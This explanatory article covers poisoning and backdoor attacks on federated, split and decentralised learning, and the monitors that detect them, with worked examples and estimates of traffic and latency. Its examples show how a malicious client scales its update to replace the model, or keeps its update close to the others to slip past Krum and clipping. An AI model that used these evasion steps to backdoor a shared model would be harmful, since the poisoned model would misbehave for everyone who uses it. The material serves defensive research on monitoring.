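# Detecting poisoning in distributed learning: client-side instrumentation, client-agnostic monitoring and their communication and latency costs

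## How distributed learning works, how it is poisoned, and what a monitor can see

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines, each of which works with data that the others do not hold. In its best-known form, federated learning, the training data stay on the phone or in the hospital where they were collected, and only the model and the changes to it are sent between machines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, but that text includes passwords and private messages. The data protection authorities of Spain and of the EU institutions, AEPD and EDPS (2025), distinguish "cross-device" systems, in which many personal devices each hold one user's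 data, from "cross-silo" systems, in which a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, each hold a great deal. One of their examples is a brain tumour model for which no single site had enough cases.

Distributed learning is vulnerable because whoever runs the training cannot see the data and, in some systems, cannot see what each participant sends back. A participant with bad data or bad intentions can therefore corrupt the model for everyone, which is called poisoning. A poisoning monitor is any mechanism that checks the training for signs of this, and what it can detect depends on where in the process it sits.

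### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, needs a server and a set of clients, the devices or organisations that train on their own data. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client takes a small batch of its own examples, computes how the model's error on that batch depends on each parameter, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next batch. After a fixed number of passes over its data, it sends back the difference between the parameters it now has and the ones it received. This difference is the client's update. (Some implementations send the new parameters themselves, and the arithmetic comes out the same.) The server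 then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client trained on, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently at 5.00, and three clients.

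| Client | Examples | Share of the data | Update | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.02 |

The contributions add up to +0.28, so the next global model is 5.28. A real system repeats this calculation for every parameter, and one of the small networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 199,210 parameters.

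Split learning divides the model instead of copying it: the client runs the first few layers and the server runs the rest. For each batch, the client passes its examples through its own layers and sends the server the resulting intermediate values, called embeddings. The server finishes the calculation, measures the error, and returns gradients, which are numbers the client uses to adjust its layers. For *Edge Intelligence on Command*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Kuchida (2025) built both forms of learning on ten Raspberry Pi computers with the open-source framework Flower. Split learning required rewriting the framework's functions to send embeddings and gradients instead of full sets of parameters. A monitor built to check updates to a whole model would therefore receive none in split learning. Poisoning is still possible, though. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed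 Learning* (Ismail and Shukla, 2023) presents three kinds of data poisoning attack against SplitFed, a hybrid of split and federated learning.

In serverless learning, also called decentralised federated learning, clients send their parameters directly to other clients over a peer-to-peer network instead of to a server, and each combines what it receives with its own. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) alternates several steps of local training with several exchanges between neighbours, so an operator can choose how much traffic to accept for closer agreement among the clients' models. No machine receives all the clients' parameters, so any check on the exchanged parameters has to run at the clients, and each client has only its neighbours' parameters to compare.

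### What poisoning is

Attacks differ in method and aim. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes two methods. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or alters examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, in federated learning usually by sending a manipulated update.

The crudest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the label, for example by relabeling a picture of a stop sign as "speed limit". *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker blends a faint copy of an example from another class into the input but keeps every label correct, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Kuchida's attacker can poison data without a computer, by smearing or blocking a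 camera lens. A lens that got dirty by accident will give the model much the same pictures.

Poisoned data affect the global model only through the update that the client computes from them, so Wei and colleagues count data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. An attacker who writes the update directly has far more influence. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, using a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make the model predict the attacker's word in half of the chosen sentences, the attacker needed 8 compromised clients when manipulating their updates and 400 when only poisoning their data.

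An untargeted attack degrades the model on all inputs. NIST classes it as an availability attack because it makes the model useless to everyone. In federated learning it usually takes a large percentage of the clients, and it shows in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on a small set of inputs. The targeted attack that is hardest for monitors to detect is the backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen. In NIST's account, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to the training images and later to the images the model is meant to get wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the attacker does not need to alter the later images. Their "semantic" backdoors respond to features that occur naturally, so a classifier might label every car with a racing stripe a bird. Accuracy on all other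 pictures stays high, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the attack.

### How one update can dominate the average

Suppose client C is malicious and wants to change the parameter by −2.0, to 3.0, where its backdoor works. If C sends −2.0, averaging dilutes the attack. C has a fifth of the data, so it contributes −0.40, A and B together contribute +0.26, and the parameter ends up at 4.86.

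So C multiplies its update by five, the inverse of its share, and sends −10.0. Its weighted contribution is then −2.0, and the global model lands at 3.26. The honest clients' updates account for the 0.26 difference from C's target of 3.0. This difference shrinks near the end of training, when honest clients have little left to correct. If A and B send +0.02 and −0.01, the same attack brings the model to 3.007. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Having more clients offers little protection, since an attacker among 100 equal clients can multiply its update by 100. In their experiments, a single attacker picked for one round brought the global model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task.

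C can also overstate how many examples it has. The server cannot count them, so if it accepts the client's reported $n_k$, C can claim 4,200 examples instead of 200. Its share rises to 0.84, and an unscaled update of −2.0 moves the model to 3.37.

Researchers disagree about how serious a threat the one-shot attack is. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that scaling updates by factors of 5 and 10 made a backdoor only slightly more successful and reduced the model's accuracy, and that scaled updates are outliers among honest ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. NIST also finds that most backdoors disappear unless the compromised clients keep taking part, except for those in parameters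 that the model otherwise hardly uses.

The slower attack, with modest poisoned updates over many rounds, is probably the better test of a monitor. The damage it does depends on when it happens. Wei and colleagues trained an image classifier for 200 rounds with a tenth of the clients compromised, and had the server select those clients unusually often. When the attackers poisoned the first 120 rounds and then left, later honest training repaired the damage. Attackers who were active in the last 60 rounds did more harm to the final model, and the effects of poisoning could last for 30 to 50 rounds after it stopped. A detection delay (the number of rounds between the start of poisoning and the alarm) that is harmless early in training can therefore be very harmful just before release.

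### Why honest clients look odd

An outlier test would catch C's −10.0 at once. It works less well against a patient attacker, because honest updates are not all alike.

If every client's data were a random sample from one common pool, the error each client measures would on average equal the error over all clients' data, and honest updates would cluster. Real clients hold what McMahan and colleagues call non-IID data (not "independent and identically distributed"). The data on a person's phone reflects that person's habits, so the error measured on it can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the overall error.

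In a modified version of the example, client A still sends +0.4. Client B is honest, but its user writes in a dialect that the others do not use, and it sends −1.5. Client C is malicious but restrained, and sends −0.3. A filter that discards the update furthest from the median will take −0.3 as the median, find A at a distance of 0.7 and B at 1.2, and discard B. The poisoned update stays in, and the model gets worse for people who write like B's user. Three clients are too few for serious statistics, but the mechanism does not depend on the number of clients. An attacker can go undetected because honest updates also vary widely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that honest clients, with their small and dissimilar data sets, routinely produce local models that overfit, drift away from the global model and score poorly.

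Monitors handle differences between clients' data in different ways. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by the angle between them and fits a statistical distribution to the benign ones to learn how much variation is normal. *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) assumes that all clients draw from the same distribution and that attackers are in the minority. Readers of a detection rate should check for the same-distribution assumption first, because a test on identically distributed data is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform on a fleet of phones.

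Detecting poisoning by comparing a client with its own past mostly fails on phones. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on free wi-fi, for a small number of rounds a day. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that detectors that follow individual clients over time fail when participation is this sporadic.

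### Three technologies that change what a monitor has to work with

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates to the server but no individual update. In the first example, each client would multiply its update by its number of examples and submit the result in disguised form. The server would recover the total of 280, but not the individual values of 200, 60 and 20, and divide it by 1,000 to get +0.28. Operators use the protocol because updates can leak training data, but it also hides attackers. When C sends its −10.0, the server recovers a total of −1,740 and cannot identify which client caused it.

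A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code others can verify and the device's owner cannot easily alter. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that without this kind of protection, a malicious client can depart from the prescribed training undetected. It also argues that these environments are poorly suited to federated learning, because they promise a secrecy that it does not need and that exposes them to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing.

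Attestation is signed evidence from a device that it ran a particular piece of code. The signature does not cover the training data, so a device that runs the correct training program on flipped labels will produce a valid signature and a poisoned update.

### Sorting monitors by two questions

A monitor that adds anything to the client requires the operator to install software or hardware on machines that belong to other people, and part of it runs within the attacker's reach. Its work on the client also takes time in every round. A monitor that reads individual clients' updates cannot be used with ordinary secure aggregation, and any copies of updates sent to it take up bandwidth.

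| | Reads an individual client's update | Reads no individual update |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds something to the client** | Client tests of single updates | Client tests of the global model; attestation; telemetry from an agent on the device |
| **Adds nothing to the client** | Update inspection | Group sums; global-model checks; telemetry from an outside sensor |

Update inspection is the classic form of client-agnostic monitoring. The server checks updates for outliers as they arrive, as *GShield* does. The clients need no new software and may not know that a monitor exists.

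In client tests, some clients act as validators, which means they test a model on their own data and report how well it did. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019), a small random set of clients evaluates each update, because sending every update to every client would require far too much communication. The scheme never assigns an update to the client that made it, since an attacker could then falsely report that its own update did well. If the validators receive only the global model, the method moves to the right-hand column of the grid and becomes compatible with secure aggregation, but it can no longer directly identify the attacker.

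Attestation requires the most from the device and does not use the update. Other client-side checks also add work. *FIDELIS* (2025), for example, has every client train a second "judge" model to detect poison. To train it, the client computes nine statistics on how the gradients change from batch to batch and summarizes them in forty-five numbers.

With group sums, the server compares totals or models from whole groups of clients. The Multi-Model Rotation system in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* keeps several lightweight models, trains them on partly overlapping sets of clients, and treats growing divergence between them as a sign of poisoning. With global-model checks, the server examines only the combined model. It can measure accuracy on its own test data, which according to NIST usually exposes untargeted attacks, or search the model for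 a backdoor. NIST is less confident about backdoor searches because most techniques target image classifiers and backdoors with a fixed trigger pattern.

Monitoring is usually called client-agnostic if it needs no access to an individual client's model, update, data or training code. Telemetry, meaning measurements such as processor load, memory use and temperature, is hard to classify because it fits that description but sits in the upper row of the grid. "Client-agnostic" is a matter of degree. A server that tests the global model on its own data needs nothing from the clients to do so, while one that compares group sums must at least assign each client to a group. The word "agnostic" also has unrelated uses in this literature. Xu and Shu (2024), in *Attack-model-agnostic defense against model poisonings in distributed learning*, use it for a defence that assumes no particular kind of attack,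 whatever access to the clients that defence may need.

Kuchida's thesis describes its monitor as model-agnostic and says that it works without access to the central server or the clients' models. The monitor reads no parameters or training data, but it relies on probes that record each device's behaviour, on reference recordings of the device both idle and training on clean data, and, in the final classification step, on the global model's accuracy and loss. A preliminary experiment interfered less with the client by filming a Raspberry Pi from outside with a thermal camera, but Kuchida judged external sensors impractical for real deployments. The version with probes also assumes that the attacker can corrupt the data but cannot tamper with the monitoring. This is plausible when the corruption comes from a smeared lens, but not when malware controls the whole phone, which is the attack Bagdasaryan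 and colleagues had in mind.

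## Estimating what a monitor costs in traffic and time

Before building a monitor, an operator can estimate most of the traffic, computation and delay it will add, using the size of the model, the speed of the clients' connections and a few guesses about computing time. The estimate should separate five quantities: the extra bytes for each client, the extra bytes at the server, the extra computation on both sides, the added round time (the seconds by which the monitor lengthens each round) and the detection delay. A monitor can add little to one and a lot to another. Telemetry takes almost no bandwidth but may need several rounds of readings before it raises an alarm, while having every client test every update can produce a result within the round but multiply the traffic by ten.

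### The calculation

In a synchronous round, the server waits for the clients' updates before it combines them. Client $k$ needs

$$t_k = \frac{8S}{D_k} + T_k + \frac{8S}{U_k}$$

seconds, where $S$ is the size of the model in megabytes, $D_k$ and $U_k$ are the client's download and upload speeds in megabits per second, and $T_k$ is its training time. The 8 converts bytes to bits. The round lasts as long as the largest $t_k$, plus the server's time for averaging, which is usually short.

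Suppose a monitor makes client $k$ download another $d_k$ megabytes, upload another $u_k$ and compute for another $c_k$ seconds. The client's extra time is

$$m_k = \frac{8d_k}{D_k} + c_k + \frac{8u_k}{U_k}$$

and the extra traffic is the sum of $d_k + u_k$ over all clients. If everything passes through the server, that sum is also the server's extra traffic.

The added round time depends on when the check can start. A client can check its own training data without waiting for the others, so the round gets longer only if any client's $t_k + m_k$ exceeds the largest $t_k$. A client that needs 50 s in a 79-second round can spend 29 s on such a check without delaying the round. A check that compares clients with each other cannot start until the last update has arrived, so it lengthens the round by the largest $m_k$ plus the server's computing time.

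*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare secure aggregation protocols. It divides the bytes by the link speed and adds computing time, separately for ordinary clients, clients with special duties and the server.

### A reference deployment

The following sections estimate the traffic and time each method adds to one example system. The system has 20 clients per round and a 40 MB model (10 million 32-bit parameters). Every client downloads at 100 Mbit/s, uploads at 20 Mbit/s and trains for 60 s.

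Without a monitor, each client spends 3.2 s downloading, 60 s training and 16 s uploading, so a round takes about 79 s. Each of the 20 clients downloads 40 MB and uploads 40 MB, for a total of 1,600 MB.

These figures assume identical clients, no compression and a server whose connection is never the bottleneck. To serve 20 clients at full speed, that connection must carry 2 Gbit/s. Real traffic is less symmetrical. In Google's first production system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), each phone also downloaded a training plan about as large as the model, while the updates it sent back compressed well.

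### Two extremes

Of the commonly discussed monitors, the one that uses the most traffic and time has every client test every other client's model. Each client downloads 19 models, or 760 MB, which takes 61 s. For all 20 clients that is 15,200 MB, or 9.5 times the baseline traffic. The round grows from 79 s to 140 s, plus the time the clients take to run the tests. If the server's connection were 1 Gbit/s instead of 2 Gbit/s, the downloads alone would take 122 s.

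Telemetry is at the low end of the range. A client that records four 8-byte readings a second produces 1,920 bytes over 60 s of training, or about 2 kB, and all the clients together produce about 38 kB per round. Uploading 2 kB takes less than a millisecond. If the client sends its readings every second, the addressing information on each network packet will be larger than the readings, but the total will still be in the kilobytes.

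A server that inspects the updates it already receives adds computation but no traffic. If each update contains 10 million numbers, comparing all 190 pairs among 20 updates takes 1.9 billion multiplications, which one processor core can do in roughly a second. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. With 6,500 clients there are 21 million pairs, and the same core would need more than a day.

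Detection delay should be estimated alongside traffic and running time, because testing less often reduces both but lengthens the delay. Running the all-against-all test in every round of a 3,000-round training job adds about 51 hours. Running it in every tenth round adds 5 hours and cuts the average extra traffic to 1,520 MB a round, but if poisoning starts just after a test, nine more rounds pass before the next one. That takes about 12 minutes in the reference deployment, and the delay matters most shortly before release.

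### Why slow clients set the pace

The example's most optimistic assumption is that all clients are identical. If one of the 20 clients uploads at 5 Mbit/s, its upload takes 64 s instead of 16 s, and the round takes 127 s for everyone. A monitor that requires each client to upload another 10 MB then adds 16 s to the round instead of 4 s.

The spread among real phones is far wider. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training times across millions of devices in Meta's production system spanned more than two orders of magnitude. When the server waited for 1,000 clients, the average round took 21 times as long as the average client took to train.

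Operators therefore don't wait for every client. Google's early system invited 130 per cent of the clients it needed and closed the round when enough had reported. Between 6 and 10 per cent dropped out because of errors, lost connections or a change in the phone's state. In one set of logs that Bonawitz and colleagues published, 75 per cent of clients completed their session, 22 per cent finished training but reported too late, and 2 per cent were interrupted. Meta's system cut clients off after 4 minutes. Some dropped out earlier, typically because someone picked up the phone or it left the wi-fi (*Green Federated Learning*, 2023).

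Under the 130 per cent rule, the reference deployment invites 26 clients. This raises the baseline traffic to between 1,840 and 2,080 MB, depending on how many of the surplus clients upload.

A cut-off limits the time a monitor can add, but the added time makes some clients miss the cut-off. If a check takes a minute on the device, a phone that used to finish in three and a half minutes now misses Meta's cut-off. The slow clients lost this way often have the most data. Huba and colleagues compared models after a million client updates by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For the clients with the most data, perplexity was 48 when the server waited for everyone and 73 when it discarded the slowest, but waiting took 131 hours instead of 19. An estimate for a client-side monitor should therefore include the share of clients that will miss the cut-off because of it.

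Published round times vary so much that a percentage overhead means little without its baseline.

| System | Clients a round | Average time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Reference deployment | 20 | 79 s |
| Google, next-word prediction, 2019 | a few hundred | 2–3 minutes |
| Google, Japanese keyboard model, before the 2026 redesign | 6,500 | 18 minutes |
| Google, English keyboard model, before the 2026 redesign | 6,500 | 14 minutes |

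*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 rounds in 38 days and 8,616 rounds in 85 days, which give the two longer times. These times include the wait for enough phones to become available. A check that adds 61 s lengthens an 18-minute round by 6 per cent and the reference round by 77 per cent. Drop-out was severe in the Japanese case, where 6.5 million of the roughly 15 million devices that received work never finished any.

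### Running the check alongside the next round

The server can also start the next round before the check on the previous one finishes. Google's early system similarly selected clients for the next round while the current one was still training. *Dordis* (2022) reports that overlapping the steps of aggregation shortened rounds by a factor of up to 2.4.

Running a monitor's check in parallel with the next training round keeps rounds shorter but delays detection. Let a round take $R$ seconds and the check $c$ seconds. If the next round waits for the check, every round takes $R + c$. If the two overlap, a round takes $R$, but the next round starts from an unchecked model, and after an alarm the operator has to discard that round and return to a saved copy. If alarms, including false ones, occur in a fraction $p$ of rounds, the discarded work averages $pR$ per round, so overlap is faster as long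 as $p$ is below $c/R$. That limit is 77 per cent of rounds for the 61-second download and 6 per cent for a 5-second check.

The check must also take no more than one round's time on each resource it uses, or unchecked models will pile up. Suppose the same 20 clients test each other's models while they train the next one. Their connections can carry 760 MB per round, but training occupies the processor for 60 of the round's 79 seconds, which leaves 19 seconds to test 19 models, or one second each. If the clients are phones, other devices usually train in the next round, so the testers' processors are free. However, the testers must stay connected for longer, and some will leave.

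The earliest study to measure the latency of this arrangement for poisoning monitors was *Blockchain-based Monitoring for Poison Attack Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2022), by Al Mallah and López. They replaced the server with a blockchain, a shared ledger that several machines maintain together, and assigned some of these machines to training and others to monitoring.

Clients keep their past updates. In each round, a client adds a fingerprint of its new update to a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of fingerprints into one 256-bit value, and only that value goes on the ledger. A monitor later requests the client's updates from a random stretch of rounds. If the client altered or reordered them, they would no longer match the ledger. The monitors send the training machines a list of reliable clients to choose from. Protection starts only after an initial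 period, when the monitors have seen enough behaviour to produce the first list.

In a small experiment, ten participants on one virtual machine trained a classifier to predict from 246 observations whether a trip was by car or train. After epoch 30 one attacker began to send random updates, and the training converged with the monitors but never without a defence. When the network grew from three workers to six and nine, the monitoring machines took longer while the training machines were unaffected. Al Mallah and López plotted these latencies but did not state them in seconds. They compared the monitored system with an undefended one, not with the same monitor run in sequence, so the convergence result does not show how much time the overlap saved.

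Overlap removes the wait but does not reduce the traffic. In the reference deployment, the ledger entry would add 32 bytes per client. If a monitor requested five past updates, the client would have to upload 200 MB, which takes 80 s. Its upload link is free for only 63 s of each round, so the monitors could not examine every client in every round. Clients would also need 4 GB of storage to keep 100 rounds of updates.

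### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training has no rounds. Each client uploads when it is ready, and the server produces a new model whenever it has received a set number of updates. Meta's system immediately replaced any client that finished or failed, so nearly all the client slots were in use all the time. Huba and colleagues found that, with many clients training at once, asynchronous training reached a target accuracy about five times as fast as synchronous training and used an eighth of the communication.

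In asynchronous training, a slow monitor on one client doesn't delay the others, which makes client-side checks more practical. Comparing clients is harder, however, because a slow client may have started from a model that the server has since replaced several times. Its update is then stale and can differ from the others for that reason alone. To distinguish stale updates from poisoned ones, a monitor needs a record of which model version each client started from.

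The same detection delay can also span more model versions when the server is asynchronous. At the largest scale that Huba and colleagues tested, the asynchronous server produced about 30 times as many new models per hour as the synchronous one, so a check that lasts as long as one synchronous round would finish about 30 models late. For asynchronous systems, it is better to give the delay in both minutes and model versions.

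The usual protocols for secure aggregation need a fixed group of clients, so Meta used a trusted execution environment on the server instead. Moving 100 updates of 20 MB into this protected hardware takes about 650 milliseconds. At that rate, the reference deployment's 800 MB of updates would take about a quarter of a second. Meta avoided most of this delay for aggregation by passing in only a 16-byte seed per client, from which the hardware could regenerate the mask hiding that client's update. A monitor inside the hardware that has to read the updates cannot avoid the delay this way.

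Google's current system takes phones out of the training loop. Each device uploads its encrypted training data once, and protected servers run all the rounds. An English keyboard model trained this way took three weeks, compared with two months for its predecessor. Client links and slow phones no longer affect the round time, and a monitor would add only server computation. But the monitor would have to be part of the program from the start, because a device releases its data only for programs that Google has already published. The decryption keys also expire, in one example from Daly and colleagues 30 days after collection starts. If collection takes six of those days, 3,000 rounds must finish in the remaining 24, which allows 11.5 minutes per round, including the monitor.

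### What secure aggregation itself costs

If an operator already uses secure aggregation, its cost belongs in the baseline. If a monitor requires it, the cost belongs to the monitor.

In the classic protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, a list of numbers as long as the update. One client adds the mask and the other subtracts it, so all masks cancel in the sum. If a client drops out halfway, its partners' masks no longer cancel, and the remaining clients must help the server reconstruct what is missing. The number of pairs grows from 190 with 20 clients to 499,500 with 1,000, which is why Bonawitz and colleagues could run the protocol only on groups of up to a few hundred. The protocol also takes four exchanges between server and clients, and the server has to wait for slow clients in each one. According to *SecEmb* (2025), later protocols need two or three exchanges, and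 one design with two servers needs only one.

Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, timed the classic protocol against a version in which each client shares masks with only 5 to 11 neighbours. The model had 60,034 parameters, and four-fifths of the clients trained while the rest evaluated. Their totals for 100 rounds give these averages per round:

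| Clients | Aggregation, classic | Aggregation, neighbours only | Protocol traffic, neighbours only | Whole round, no protection | Whole round, neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 s | 0.09 s | 2.5 MB | 63 s | 98 s |
| 40 | 1.79 s | 0.25 s | 10.0 MB | 103 s | 160 s |
| 70 | 8.14 s | 0.49 s | 17.7 MB | 180 s | 279 s |

With seven times as many clients, the classic protocol took 72 times as long, and the neighbour version took less than six times as long. Whole rounds grew by 35 to 99 s, far more than the protocol's own computation can explain. All the clients ran in a simulation on one computer, so the simulator probably caused most of that gap. The 70-client figures come from a single run.

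The traffic is about 30 per cent more than the same number of plain 32-bit updates would need, a surplus of roughly 75 kB per client. The experiment used only one model size, so it is unclear whether this surplus is fixed or grows with the model. In the reference deployment, a fixed surplus would add almost nothing, while one that grows with the model would add 12 MB and 5 s per client. Aggregation time is just as uncertain. If all of it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a pessimistic assumption, aggregation with 10 million parameters and 20 clients would take between 15 and 42 s. An operator should still measure the protocol on the real model before assuming that its overhead is negligible. An optional feature that let clients verify the server's sum roughly doubled the traffic.

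For very large groups, recent protocols have each client send one message and give the remaining work to a small committee of clients. Mehmood and colleagues compared two of these protocols for 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, using measured computing times and calculated transfer times. The older protocol, OPA, took 298 s, including 211 s of server computation. Their own, DisAgg, took 65 s, including 9 s of server computation, but a committee member's computing time rose from 0.2 s to 19 s. With a million clients and a million parameters, each member would have to download 12 GB, which takes ten minutes at the 20 MB/s they assume. A larger committee reduces this to 269 MB but loses some of the speed. Averaging the load over all clients would hide how much falls on committee members, and the same applies to monitors that rely on a few validators.

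Extra protections add time. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that its protection adds 1.6 s for the user and 6.0 s for the server to an existing protocol, Flamingo, with 256 clients. Protected hardware can add much less overhead. Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues (2026) report in *SCALE-FL* that their design, which combines cryptography with small protected enclaves, has an overhead of 1 per cent relative to plain federated learning.

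### How fine-tuning adapters change the sums

The reference model is small compared with language models. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 GB, and uploading it at 20 Mbit/s would take an hour and a half. Clients that adapt such a model therefore usually leave its own parameters unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters.

A common kind of adapter places two thin matrices beside a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thin ones might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With two such adapters in each of 32 layers, a client sends 4.2 million parameters, or 8.4 MB at 16 bits each. Each client downloads the full model once, in about 19 minutes, and then exchanges only adapters.

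| Per round, 20 clients | 40 MB model | 8.4 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline traffic | 1,600 MB | 336 MB |
| Baseline time, with 60 s of training | 79 s | 64 s |
| All-against-all testing, added traffic | 15,200 MB | 3,190 MB |
| All-against-all testing, added download time | 61 s | 13 s |
| Telemetry, added per client | 2 kB | 2 kB |

Traffic falls to about a fifth in every case, which makes some previously impractical schemes practical. Five past updates for a blockchain monitor would total 42 MB and take 17 s to upload, well within the time the link is idle.

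Adapters reduce traffic, but not the computation for monitors that have to run the model. An adapter works only with the model it belongs to, so a client that tests 19 adapters has to run all 7 billion parameters over its test data 19 times. If one pass takes 10 s, the tests take more than three minutes, while the downloads take 13 s. The main constraint is then the client's processor rather than its connection. Monitors that only do arithmetic on the updates have less work with 4.2 million numbers than with 10 million.

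## Inspecting each client's update at the server

In update inspection, the server checks each client's update before averaging and sets how much it counts. An operator can add this check between two rounds, and it then covers every phone already deployed. It is therefore the obvious monitor to try first where the server can read individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

Depending on the method, the server compares an update with a fixed limit, the other updates in the round, an update it computed itself, or the client's own earlier updates. Methods also differ in how they handle suspicious updates. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, distinguish detection, which identifies suspected clients and removes their updates, from prevention, which only weakens the updates' effect. With prevention alone, the operator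 doesn't learn which clients to investigate.

### Limiting the size of an update

Norm clipping is the simplest preventive method. The norm of an update is its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The operator sets a limit $M$, and the server shrinks any update that exceeds it:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

The server leaves an update unchanged if its norm is below $M$. It scales a larger update down to a norm of exactly $M$, keeping its direction. In the one-parameter example from the first section, a limit of 0.5 changes client C's update from −10.0 to −0.5. Its contribution to the average falls from −2.0 to −0.10, and the global model ends at 5.16 instead of 3.26.

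Clipping slows an attacker but does not stop one. C can still contribute −0.10 in every round, which adds up to −2.0 after 20 rounds if the honest clients' updates don't offset it. The same limit cuts the honest dialect speaker's update from −1.5 to −0.5.

### Choosing the update closest to its neighbours

Krum compares the updates with each other and keeps the one with the closest neighbours. The operator first decides how many malicious clients, $f$, the method should withstand among the $n$ clients in the round. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), $n$ must be larger than $2f + 2$. The server then calculates a score for each update:

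$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to update $i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and ignores the others.

Suppose five clients send updates to a model with two parameters. A, B and C are honest and have similar data, D is honest but has unusual data, and E is malicious. With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, each score is the sum of the two smallest squared distances.

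| Client | Update | Squared distances to the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | B 1, C 2, D 20, E 128 | 3 |
| B | (3, 3) | A 1, C 1, D 13, E 145 | 2 |
| C | (3, 4) | B 1, A 2, D 18, E 162 | 3 |
| D | (6, 1) | B 13, C 18, A 20, E 180 | 31 |
| E | (−6, −5) | A 128, B 145, C 162, D 180 | 273 |

Krum selects B's update, (3, 3). An equally weighted average would have given (1.6, 1.2), because E shifts the mean towards itself. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates. If it keeps three, the result is the mean of A, B and C, about (2.67, 3.33).

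D's data have no influence in either version, although D is honest. E can get its malicious update accepted by staying close to the others. If it sends (3, 3.5), its score is 0.5, the lowest, and Krum adopts its update whole. An update that close to the others can do little harm in a model with two parameters, but much more in a model with millions.

Two related methods work on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, which gives (3, 3) for the original five updates. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, which gives (2.67, 2.33). Both need less computation than Krum because they don't compare pairs of updates, but neither identifies suspicious clients.

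### Comparing updates with one the server trusts

Krum relies on honest clients being in the majority. FLTrust replaces that assumption with a small, clean data set at the server. In each round the server trains the global model on these data, just as a client would, and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score based on the angle between the client's update and the reference:

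$$S_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The server rescales every update to the norm of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

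If the reference update for the five clients is (3, 4), clients A, B and C receive scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00. D receives 0.72, and E, whose cosine is −0.97, receives 0. The aggregated update is about (3.46, 3.30). Unlike Krum, FLTrust includes D's update, but with less weight than those of A, B and C.

FLTrust needs clean data at the server, which can be hard to obtain. A hospital consortium may be able to assemble a representative set, but a keyboard company that adopted federated learning to avoid collecting messages has none. If the server's data lack a dialect, the reference update lacks it too. Dou and colleagues consider FLTrust's assumption unrealistic and propose SafeFL, in which the server makes its own test data. The server first records the global models from 25 to 30 rounds, using only the largest cluster of similar client models in each round. It then constructs 100 artificial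 examples such that training on them moves the model along the same path. After that, it measures the error of every client's model on these examples and keeps the largest group of models with similar errors.

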